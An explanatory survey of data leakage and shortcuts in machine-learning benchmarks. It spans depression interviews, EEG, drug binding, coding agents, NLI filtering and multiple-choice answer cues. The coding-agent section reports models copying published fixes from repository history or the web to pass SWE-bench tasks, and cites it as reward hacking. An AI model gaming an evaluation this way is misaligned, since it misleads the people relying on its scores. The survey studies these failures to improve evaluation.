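DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews with people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Researchers train models to predict depression from the transcripts, and several have reported better results when the model also receives Ellie's prompts.

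Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that Ellie's questions revealed the answer. If a participant mentions a past diagnosis, Ellie asks follow-ups such as "do you still go to therapy now", so her questions alone reveal something about the participant's history. They trained two kinds of model on either the participants' words or Ellie's prompts. A graph-based model scored an F1 of 0.85 on the participants' words and 0.88 on Ellie's prompts. A BERT-based model scored 0.72 and 0.84. It still scored 0.84 when given only the prompts from the second half of each interview, where most of the mental health questions come, but 0.60 with only those from the first half.

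The evaluation set has only 35 interviews. The graph-based model's scores correspond to 30 correct classifications from the participants' words and 31 from Ellie's prompts, so the prompts' apparent advantage may rest on a single person. The BERT-based model's scores correspond to 26 and 30. The experiment does show that the prompts are highly informative without the participants' answers.

The same group studied the question again in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), using a test set of 47 other interviews.

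| Model and input | 35 development interviews | 47 test interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph-based, interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer, participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Including Ellie's prompts slightly raised the graph-based model's score on the test set and clearly lowered the score of Longformer, a BERT-style model for long texts. With only the participants' words as input, the graph-based model's score fell from 0.85 on the 35 development interviews to 0.59 on the test set, the largest drop in the table that didn't involve the prompts. Watawana and colleagues had chosen each model's settings by its score on the development interviews, which inflates that score. Many published results on DAIC-WOZ are for the same 35 interviews, so they may be too high even if the model never received Ellie's prompts.

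Stronger evidence of a leak comes from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people. Longformer scored 0.98 on the interviewers' words and 0.79 on the participants'. Interviewers in a real clinic also adapt their questions, so this information will sometimes be available in practice, but a system that relies on it is mostly picking up what the interviewer has already found out.

The fix is to leave out the interviewer's turns, which doesn't require a new version of the dataset. Not all researchers do this. Watawana and colleagues cite several recent systems that use both sides of the interview, and argue that these systems' gains may come from the interviewer's script.

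### Brain signals recorded in blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 categories, for half a second each, and trained a classifier to name the category from the EEG. The classifier was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Each person saw all 50 photographs of a category in one block. EEG signals drift over time regardless of what someone is looking at, and the researchers had split every block between the training and test sets, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the block. In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in several ways.

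- They gave the classifier a single millisecond of signal from a random moment. It still scored 92.9%, though so short a sample can't show how the brain's response to a picture unfolds.
- They filtered out the slowest parts of the signal, and accuracy fell from about 93% to about 32%.
- They tested the classifier only on blocks it hadn't trained on, and accuracy fell to chance. As each person saw each category in only one block, this test also required the classifier to work across different people, which is harder.
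- They recorded a new volunteer who saw the categories in random order. Every classifier they tried was at chance.
- They divided those new recordings into blocks and gave all the pictures in a block the same label, whatever they showed. Accuracy rose to the levels reached on the original data.

The last test is the most convincing because the labels were unrelated to the pictures and only the time of recording could have predicted them.

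A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), argues that showing categories in rapid random order suppresses the signals a classifier needs, and that blocks are the better design. If so, chance performance on the intermixed recordings doesn't prove that the original classifier learned nothing about the pictures. When the test with block labels was repeated for the reply, accuracy rose by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the earlier study. Both sides found some inflation but disagree about its size, and the field has no agreed clean version of the data. Showing each category in several separate blocks per person, and keeping some of those blocks for testing, would address both objections.

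### Drug discovery

PDBbind is a collection of proteins bound to small molecules, with the measured strength of each bond. Developers train models on it to predict how strongly a possible drug will bind, and have usually tested them on CASF-2016. Many of the protein-molecule pairs in that test set closely resemble pairs in the training data, so a model can do well by reproducing the binding strength of a similar pair.

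In 2025, Graber and colleagues released PDBbind CleanSplit, which has minimal overlap between its training and test sets. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that the 2020 method graphDelta came second when trained and tested on the new split, while methods from 2023 and 2024 did significantly worse. It concludes that the newer models were no better at generalising. That is a reasonable reading, but removing overlap can also shrink the training set, which may hurt some models more than others.

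*Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), an earlier repair, regrouped the collection so that similar proteins and molecules stayed on the same side of the split. Models trained on the ordinary version scored higher on the new test set than the same models retrained on the clean split, because they had already trained on some of the test complexes. On an independent set of measurements, the retrained models generally did much better. So the leak had inflated test scores and also made the models worse at their real task. The researchers also removed faulty structures and made the units consistent, which may account for part of the improvement.

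*HonestAffinity* (2026) gives the reported drops on this split as 0.10 to 0.20 in Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match. It uses the leak-proof version as its main test but also reports results on CASF-2016 for comparison with earlier work.

### Coding agents

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real software problems. Each of its 2,294 tasks starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The system receives the issue and a copy of the program's code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests written for the original fix. Because each problem has already been solved, the solution may be in the issue itself, in the code's recorded history or on the web.

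In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing solutions by an agent based on GPT-4. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it contained the fix. Another 78 (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but passed because the tests were weak. Removing both groups lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97% in one part of the paper and to 5.49% in another. The official score included 35 more passes that Aleithan and colleagues could not confirm. Counting those 35 as failures gives 3.97%, and counting them as sound gives 5.49%.

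The giveaways account for only 3.6 points of the 8.5-point drop from 12.47% to 3.97%, and even that may be an overestimate. Aleithan and colleagues write that models received the comments as well as the issue, but OpenAI describes the input as the issue text alone, which would exclude any answers given in the comments. A model may also be able to solve a task without the giveaway.

They then collected newer issues without giveaways, and the agent solved 0.55% of them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found a similar gap with its own set of recent issues. The best system solved 19.25% of those, compared with 43.20% in a matching run on the older benchmark. Neither gap isolates the effect of giveaways, because newer issues also reduce contamination and may be harder.

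SWE-bench Verified, the best-known cleaned variant, didn't address giveaways. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks to remove unclear issues and unfair tests, and released the 500 best in 2024. Aleithan and colleagues found the fix in the issue or comments for 33% of the agent's passes on this version too.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was faulty grading. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, without counting any flaws in the other 362. In one, the hidden tests require a specific function name that does not appear in the issue. The second reason was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google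 could all reproduce original fixes or task details from memory.

The two faults reinforce each other because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the unstated details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still publishes results on 484 of the tasks. It blocks internet access and deletes all of the code's history after the date of the issue, so that a model can't find the later fix there.

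OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 longer public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. SWE-Bench Pro also leaked answers through repository history and the web. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that closing this leak lowered scores from 87.1% to 73.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's Composer 2.5, but by less than a point for the older Opus 4.6.

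Figures in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) show why a copied answer shouldn't simply count as a failure. One leading model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Counting every copied answer as a failure would have lowered the model's score by 48 points, while preventing the copying lowered it by about 16.

The revised benchmark blocks web access, removes the fixes from the code's history, and repairs or drops 480 of the 731 tasks. The main fault was in the grading program or its set-up in 247 of those 480 tasks, tests that demanded something unstated in 141, and giveaways in the instructions in only 22. Scores on the 642 remaining tasks run from 87.2% to 99.4%. Closing the leak should have lowered scores, but accepting correct solutions that the old version rejected and testing newer models should have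 raised them. The changes can't prevent a model from remembering a fix that was in its training data.

### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey sorts leaks into three groups. In the first, training and test data aren't kept apart, as with the copied functions in BigVul. In the second, the model receives an input it shouldn't have, such as Ellie's follow-up questions or a fix quoted in an issue. In the third, the test set doesn't represent the cases of scientific interest, for instance because it is older than the training data or depends on it, as the EEG recordings did. A better split can fix the first kind and often the third, but it doesn't remove an input the model shouldn't have. The survey counts affected papers, so it doesn't show how much leaks typically add to a score.

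## Does a lower score on the cleaned version prove that the model was using the shortcut?

No. A model's score falls after pruning whenever it did better on the deleted items than on the rest, whatever the reason. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items contain a cue that reveals the answer, and a model that uses the cue gets 95% of those right and 65% of the others. Deleting the 300 items lowers its score from 74% (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 65) to 65%. A second model that ignores the cue but finds the same 300 items easy could have the same accuracy on both groups, and its score would fall by the same amount.

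A researcher can tell the two models apart by keeping the 300 items and disabling the cue. If the first model got its extra points only from the cue, its accuracy on those items drops to 65%, and so does its overall score. The second model still scores 74%.

### Other explanations and how to test them

| What else could lower the score | How to check |
|---|---|
| The deleted items were easier | Disable or move the cue and keep the items |
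| The mix of question types changed | Compare scores within each type, or weight the types as they were before |
| Wrong or disputed labels make up more of what remains | Have several people relabel a sample of the remaining items |
| The edit removed useful information along with the cue | Make a similar edit that spares the cue, and test people on the edited items |
| The filter selected items that one model gets wrong | Filter again with unrelated models |

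A random-removal control tests only whether the drop could be due to chance. In the example, deleting 300 items at random would leave the score between about 72% and 76% in 95% of cases, so chance can't explain a fall to 65%. But a random sample has about the same proportion of easy items as the original, so the control can't show whether the score fell because the deleted items were easy or because they gave away the answer. A stricter control would delete 300 items that lack the cue but are about as easy, judged for instance by people who never see the cue.

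The mix of items in a benchmark can decide which model comes first. Xu and Gao also audited AFTraj, another benchmark about finding the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. Of its 163 test runs, 108 had a planted error and 55 failed naturally. A simple classifier that reads one step at a time was right on 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. They tied at 82 correct runs each, but GPT-4.1 would have won if a smaller share of the errors had been planted and lost if a larger share had been. Subject matter may explain part of the difference between planted and natural errors, because all the failures in coding tasks were planted.

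Pruning can also raise a score. In the same data, GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier got wrong, so deleting every run that the classifier got right would raise GPT-4.1's score from 50.3% to 56.8%.

Removing useful information can lower a score just as removing a shortcut can. In the benchmark where the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, Xu and Gao also deleted all the reasoning, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.1%. Moving the cue to a later step had lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so the model was relying mostly on the content of the reasoning.

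An unchanged score doesn't prove that a model ignored the shortcut either, because the edit may have left much of the shortcut in place. Xu and Gao reworded the step that contained the error, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. But their simple classifier still found that step in 273 of 285 reworded runs, which means that much of the wording cue had survived.

### Filtering with 18 different models

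AFLite's results depend on which language model supplies the embeddings. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried 18 models in that role. They changed AFLite to filter the evaluation items without learning from them, and trained the models under test on unfiltered data. Any change in a model's score therefore came from the choice of test items.

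On SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, filtering with a stronger model generally produced lower scores. Most of the 18 models tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Guessing gives about 33%. Scores on the common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this is to be expected. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

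Models did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, even though the copy under test was trained separately. Nearly all of them dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. The top model's drop is weak evidence because it had no room to rise, but models in the middle could have risen or fallen, so their drops are hard to attribute to chance.

Something similar happens when people write items to fool a particular model. The writers of the second and third rounds of ANLI, an inference benchmark, targeted RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues found that it scored clearly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. Because the writers were looking for items that RoBERTa-Large got wrong, its very low score is weak evidence of how it compares with the others.

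Filtering also left a higher share of items with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each of the SNLI and MultiNLI items, and at least three had to agree. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, lower on those that remained, and lowest after filtering with the strongest models. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

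Mislabelled items alone could cause a large fall in a model's score. Suppose 50 of a dataset's 1,000 items are mislabelled, and a filter deletes 800 correctly labelled items that models predict easily. The share of mislabelled items would rise from 5% to 25%, so the score of a model that always gave the true answer would fall from 95% to 75%.

### Is filtering a good way to fix a benchmark?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a lower score doesn't prove the model was using the shortcut. They also argued that collecting items that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. One of their objections is that filtering rewards models for being different from the model used for filtering, even if they are no better.

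In an extreme case, models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the maintainer keeps only the 100 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%. A developer could exploit this by avoiding A's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering removes whatever the filtering model already does well. A reading test should cover the full range of reading skills, including those that most models have mastered. They would rather start with a broad set of items and have experts add new ones to counter the artefacts, check the labels more thoroughly, and make the test harder or larger.

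There is also a reasonable case for filtering. Bowman and Dahl accept that it can remove items that are easy because of trivial artefacts, and that it lets researchers keep producing hard tests with their existing methods. Their figures also suggest that a small set of hard items would be much cheaper than the large set needed to compare models that score near 100%. Reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and by their optimistic estimate, 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

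Phang and colleagues don't reject filtering either. They found that it made the tests harder for models in general, and they think disputed items can be valuable if the score accounts for the disagreement, for instance by asking models to predict how people's answers divide. They suggest using several filtering models together to reduce the unfairness to any one of them, although this wouldn't solve the problem with the labels. Le Bras and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data did better on HANS, which also supports filtering, but for training data rather than test data.

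A filtered set seems useful as a hard supplement to the full benchmark. But a lower score on it is weak evidence that a particular model relied on the shortcut, especially if that model or a closely related one was used to filter the data.

### Do models use the shortcut when they can see the whole item?

A high partial-input baseline is also hard to interpret, because a model trained on whole items may not use the same cues as the probe. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one RoBERTa model on whole SNLI items, which scored 91%, and another on the hypotheses alone, which scored 70%.

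They then chose test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had got right. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and get the new item wrong.

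The RoBERTa model trained on whole items got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, compared with 16% for the word-based classifier, so it must have used the premise in most cases. Its accuracy ranged from 90% on contradictions rewritten as entailments to 42% on neutral items rewritten as entailments. Its usual accuracy is 91%, so cues in the hypothesis may still have misled it at times, though the rewritten items may also have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show only that a model might be ignoring part of the input.

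A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that the answer depends on the dataset. It replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label, and counted how often models changed their original prediction of "entailment" or "contradiction". Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Reading comprehension models changed their answers more than 95% of the time after a similar swap, even though probes given only part of the input had done very well on those datasets.

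In the same study, training one model, T5-large, on extra items with swapped premises raised its rate of changed answers on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%. How much a model relies on part of the input can therefore change greatly without affecting its score. However, a model that just looks for words shared by the two sentences would also pass the swap test, because random pairs share few words.

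In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six common-sense benchmarks for pairs of multiple-choice questions in which each question's right answer was also a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, for example "the sun" and "the rain", so that a model that ignores the question can't do better than guessing, as with Niven and Kao's mirrored items.

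Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on these 820 questions as on the originals. The reported correlations imply that only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order when the prompt contained five worked examples, and three when it contained ten. This is good evidence that no model's rank depended mainly on the shortcut. The models could still all have gained from it by similar amounts, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

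### BenchMarker's narrower definition of a shortcut

A model that receives only the options can choose the right answer in different ways. In the earlier example of the soda can, it might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three items don't break down naturally, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. In BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues count only the first method as a shortcut.

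Their procedure has three steps.

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone, then guess what the question was.
2. A judge model decides whether the guessed question means the same as the real one.
3. The item counts as having a shortcut if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. The majority of the three models decides.

The models answered 83% of TruthfulQA questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of the questions met the narrower definition.

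To validate GPT-5 as the judge, people compared the guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with them 82% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.61). A judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. Two people agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 items, so GPT-5 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

This shows that the judge can tell whether two questions match, but not that a match rules out a shortcut. The models choose an answer before they guess the question, so one could pick the soda can as the odd one out and then think of a question that fits. A model may also remember the question. BenchMarker found that 47% of the TruthfulQA items it checked were online, so some of the drop from 83% to 6% could reflect memory rather than reasoning.

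Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They examined the reasoning that three models wrote while answering science questions from the options alone. When a model tried to work out the missing question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. Reasoning that relied on shallow cues was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The researchers treat this as soft evidence because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

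They also repaired one item by changing the cue. The question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

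### What changes when the flagged items are removed

BenchMarker tested ten models on 12 benchmarks and then removed the items flagged for shortcuts. The ranking didn't change, and GPT-5's score went from 87.8% to 87.7%. This suggests that the flagged shortcuts didn't determine which model came first. But removing a small share of items is unlikely to reorder models whose scores range from 53% to 88%, so the unchanged ranking is fairly weak evidence.

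Writing faults had a larger effect. BenchMarker checks items against 19 rules from education research, such as having only one right answer and making every wrong option plausible. Removing items that broke at least two rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and raised GPT-5's score to 95.8%. In the random-removal control, GPT-5's score also rose, to 91.6%, on samples of the same size. Random deletion shouldn't raise the average score, so the samples must have matched the number of items left in each benchmark. That would mean about half of GPT-5's gain came from the changed mix of benchmarks.

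BenchMarker also found that earlier repairs introduced new faults. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, cut the share of items with more than one right answer from 18% to 4%, but the share with options that didn't fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU with wrong options written by a language model. The share of items in which an option marked wrong was right rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible options rose from 7% to 17%. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that fall may come from models choosing right answers that the benchmark marks as wrong.

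These percentages come from language-model judges, which are less reliable on writing faults than on shortcuts. On writing faults, the best single judge agreed with people 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed 74%.

Asking a model to fix the faults didn't work well either. When three models rewrote TruthfulQA questions, the share of questions that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the questions gained a new fault.

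### The dispute over choices-only success

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, take a stricter view, arguing that any above-chance accuracy from the answer options alone casts doubt on what a benchmark measures, since the model hasn't seen the question. They trained a model on the options alone and found that it beat guessing on many popular benchmarks. BenchMarker's developers reply that such figures overstate the problem because they don't account for how the model succeeded. Working out the missing question and then answering it takes knowledge and reasoning that the test may well be meant to measure.

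The two sides partly agree. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model that can use a shortcut won't necessarily use it when it also sees the question. Balepur and colleagues accept that models sometimes succeed from the answer choices alone because of shallow cues, and that benchmark makers should remove those cues.

They disagree mainly about what a multiple-choice score should mean. Chandak and colleagues argue that picking the right answer from a list is a different and usually easier task than producing it, and that users rarely supply a list that contains the right answer. By that standard, even careful reasoning from the options is a problem. They would hide the options, let the model write its own answer, and have a second model compare it with the correct one.

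One study compared its own grading method with multiple choice on difficult maths problems, where a program can check written answers reliably. Agreement with the program was 0.97 for the study's method and 0.26 for multiple choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, it had given the model credit for a problem that the model couldn't solve without the options. Lucky guesses would also produce these errors, so the result doesn't show how many were due to shortcuts.

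It is still a strong reason not to read a multiple-choice score as the share of questions a model could answer unaided. It is less clear whether such scores rank models correctly. Balepur and Rudinger found a stable ranking, but both of their tests were multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of several models changed when the models had to write their own answers.

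## Can a benchmark be made free of shortcuts?

Maintainers can remove the cues they know about, but no test can show that none are left. On several repaired benchmarks, a trained model can still pick the right answer without seeing the question, in one case 93% of the time. Changing the test format removes some shortcuts more thoroughly, but each new format introduces its own errors.

### What is left after cleaning

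Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training set or, if there was none, on a random half of the test questions, and scored it on questions it hadn't trained on. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the different numbers of options.

| Benchmark | Origin | Guessing | Options only | Kappa |
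|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | Cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | Successor to SWAG | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Replacement for the original multiple-choice format | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | Revision of MMMU | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | Expansion of GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
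| MMLU | Questions largely from human exams | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

The options in MMLU-Pro reveal more about the correct answer, relative to guessing, than those in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a language model add cues. Their probe scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written every question and option from source documents.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. It found absurd wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions. It also found language mistakes in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions. The 68.6% figure exaggerates the difference between right and wrong endings because each question has three wrong endings. If mistakes were independent, about 32%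 of wrong endings would contain one.

When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the context or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, including some wrong ones. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, gave the same right answer to 43% of the questions and the same wrong answer to 26%.

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems. Models prompted with only the answer options score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained probe scores higher. One possible reason is that the selection removed questions with two acceptable endings, which a probe can't reliably get right, while the remaining wrong endings still come from the old language model used for HellaSwag.

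The 51% for MMMU-Pro is less certain. Chandak and colleagues combined the benchmark's text and screenshot versions. If their random split could separate the two versions of a question, about half of the test items would have had a copy in the training data. A model that memorised those and guessed the rest would score about 55%. Other evidence suggests that MMMU-Pro still has shortcuts. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that nine vision models scored between 22% and 33% on it without the images, though they had the questions and could use what they knew about the subject.

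Any probe's score is only a lower bound on what the options give away, apart from sampling error. Before its training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options, and after it 41%, though the benchmark was the same. A better probe might score higher still. On a test with two options, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + d/2

where d, the total variation distance, measures how different the pairs with the right answer first are from the pairs with it second. It is 0 if the two kinds of pair are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The 83% on TruthfulQA implies that d is at least about 0.66, but nobody can calculate its true value from a limited sample of questions.

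An auditor also cannot list every possible shortcut and test for each. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### A legal exam filtered against one model

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether questions that are free of shortcuts for one model are also free of them for others. The questions come from a Ukrainian exam for prospective appeal-court judges, which has 11,990 usable four-option questions with official answers. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform minor everyday transactions. A wrong option has "various" instead of "minor", which isn't the civil code's wording, so someone who knows the code might spot the right option without seeing the question.

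Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options for each item eight times, in random orders and without the question. Ovcharov then deleted every item that Haiku got right at least five times, because random guessing would do that well on only 2.7% of items. This left 8,128 items, or 68%. Without the question, Haiku's accuracy was 38.3% on the full set and 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing.

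Filtering a benchmark with a model is bound to lower that model's score, so Ovcharov also tested 18 models that had no part in the selection. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly without being given the question.

Some of the other scores needed a correction for answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" 92% of the time, and A is the right answer to 29% of these items. To estimate the score such a habit would produce on its own, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers at each of the four positions by the share of right answers there, then added the results. For Llama this gives 28.7%, almost its whole score.

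| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

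The other 12 held-out models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, had excesses between −1.4 and +1.6 points. A maintainer who checked the filtered set with only those 12 would have concluded that it was clean.

The filter did find real leaks. GPT-5.6 answered 78.9% of a sample of the deleted items correctly without the question, which implies a score of about 60% on the whole exam before filtering. Filtering lowered its score by about 9 points, compared with 18 for Haiku. The filter mostly failed to remove items that stronger models could exploit but Haiku couldn't. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies, which should catch more of these items but can't catch those that only the next generation of models will be able to exploit.

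The exam has been public since July 2024, so some models may have memorized it. Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, since a model could only match the wording if it had seen the exam in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Without the question, they were no more likely to pick the right answer on those items than on others. However, the margins of error are nearly 20 points either way, and the test didn't include GPT-5.6, so memorization may explain some of the excess.

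Simple cues explain very little of the models' success. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the wording of the options would score 12.8%. The stronger models probably recognise which option states the law correctly, and BenchMarker's narrower definition would not count all such successes as shortcuts.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. On 197 items, this lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 38.6% to 16.8% when it wasn't shown the question. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because someone could avoid whichever option the model picks. But avoiding that option and guessing among the other three would score only 27.7%. The repair therefore seems more promising than Ovcharov suggests, though a probe trained on the new options would be a stricter test.

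The same test found no shortcut in the answer options of LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss university law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items without the question, and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with it. In all of these items, the question contains a numbered list of statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing on their own. Hiding the question also hid the statements, so the result doesn't rule out cues within them, such as the word "always" appearing more often in false statements. To check for those cues, an auditor could show the statements and hide the rest of the question.

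### Should any single word predict the answer?

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark without shortcuts is a sensible goal. Gardner and colleagues set the strictest standard, that no single word should carry information about the label. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. In reviews, "amazing" would have to occur as often in negative sentences, such as "It's amazing that anyone finished the pizza", as in positive ones.

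They also show mathematically why people rarely produce such data. Suppose writers think of equal numbers of positive and negative sentences with the word "amazing", but reject a share r of the negative ones because they sound odd. For every positive sentence, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive sentences is

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more sentences in the same way won't bring it back to 50%, but it will make the imbalance easier to detect. The z-test for single features gives a z of about 0.5 if the word occurs 100 times and 5.3 if it occurs 10,000 times.

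Editing existing items can help. Under some strong simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues prove that edits remove imbalances in how often words appear with each label if, for each word, they change the label about half the time. Edits to the questions in BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, came fairly close to that rate, and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable imbalance. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the imbalances were about as large as before.

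Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words isn't enough. Their example is a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can memorise the pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will get "not very good" wrong. If pairs were balanced too, a model could still memorise longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn, since each text would have to occur equally often with every label.

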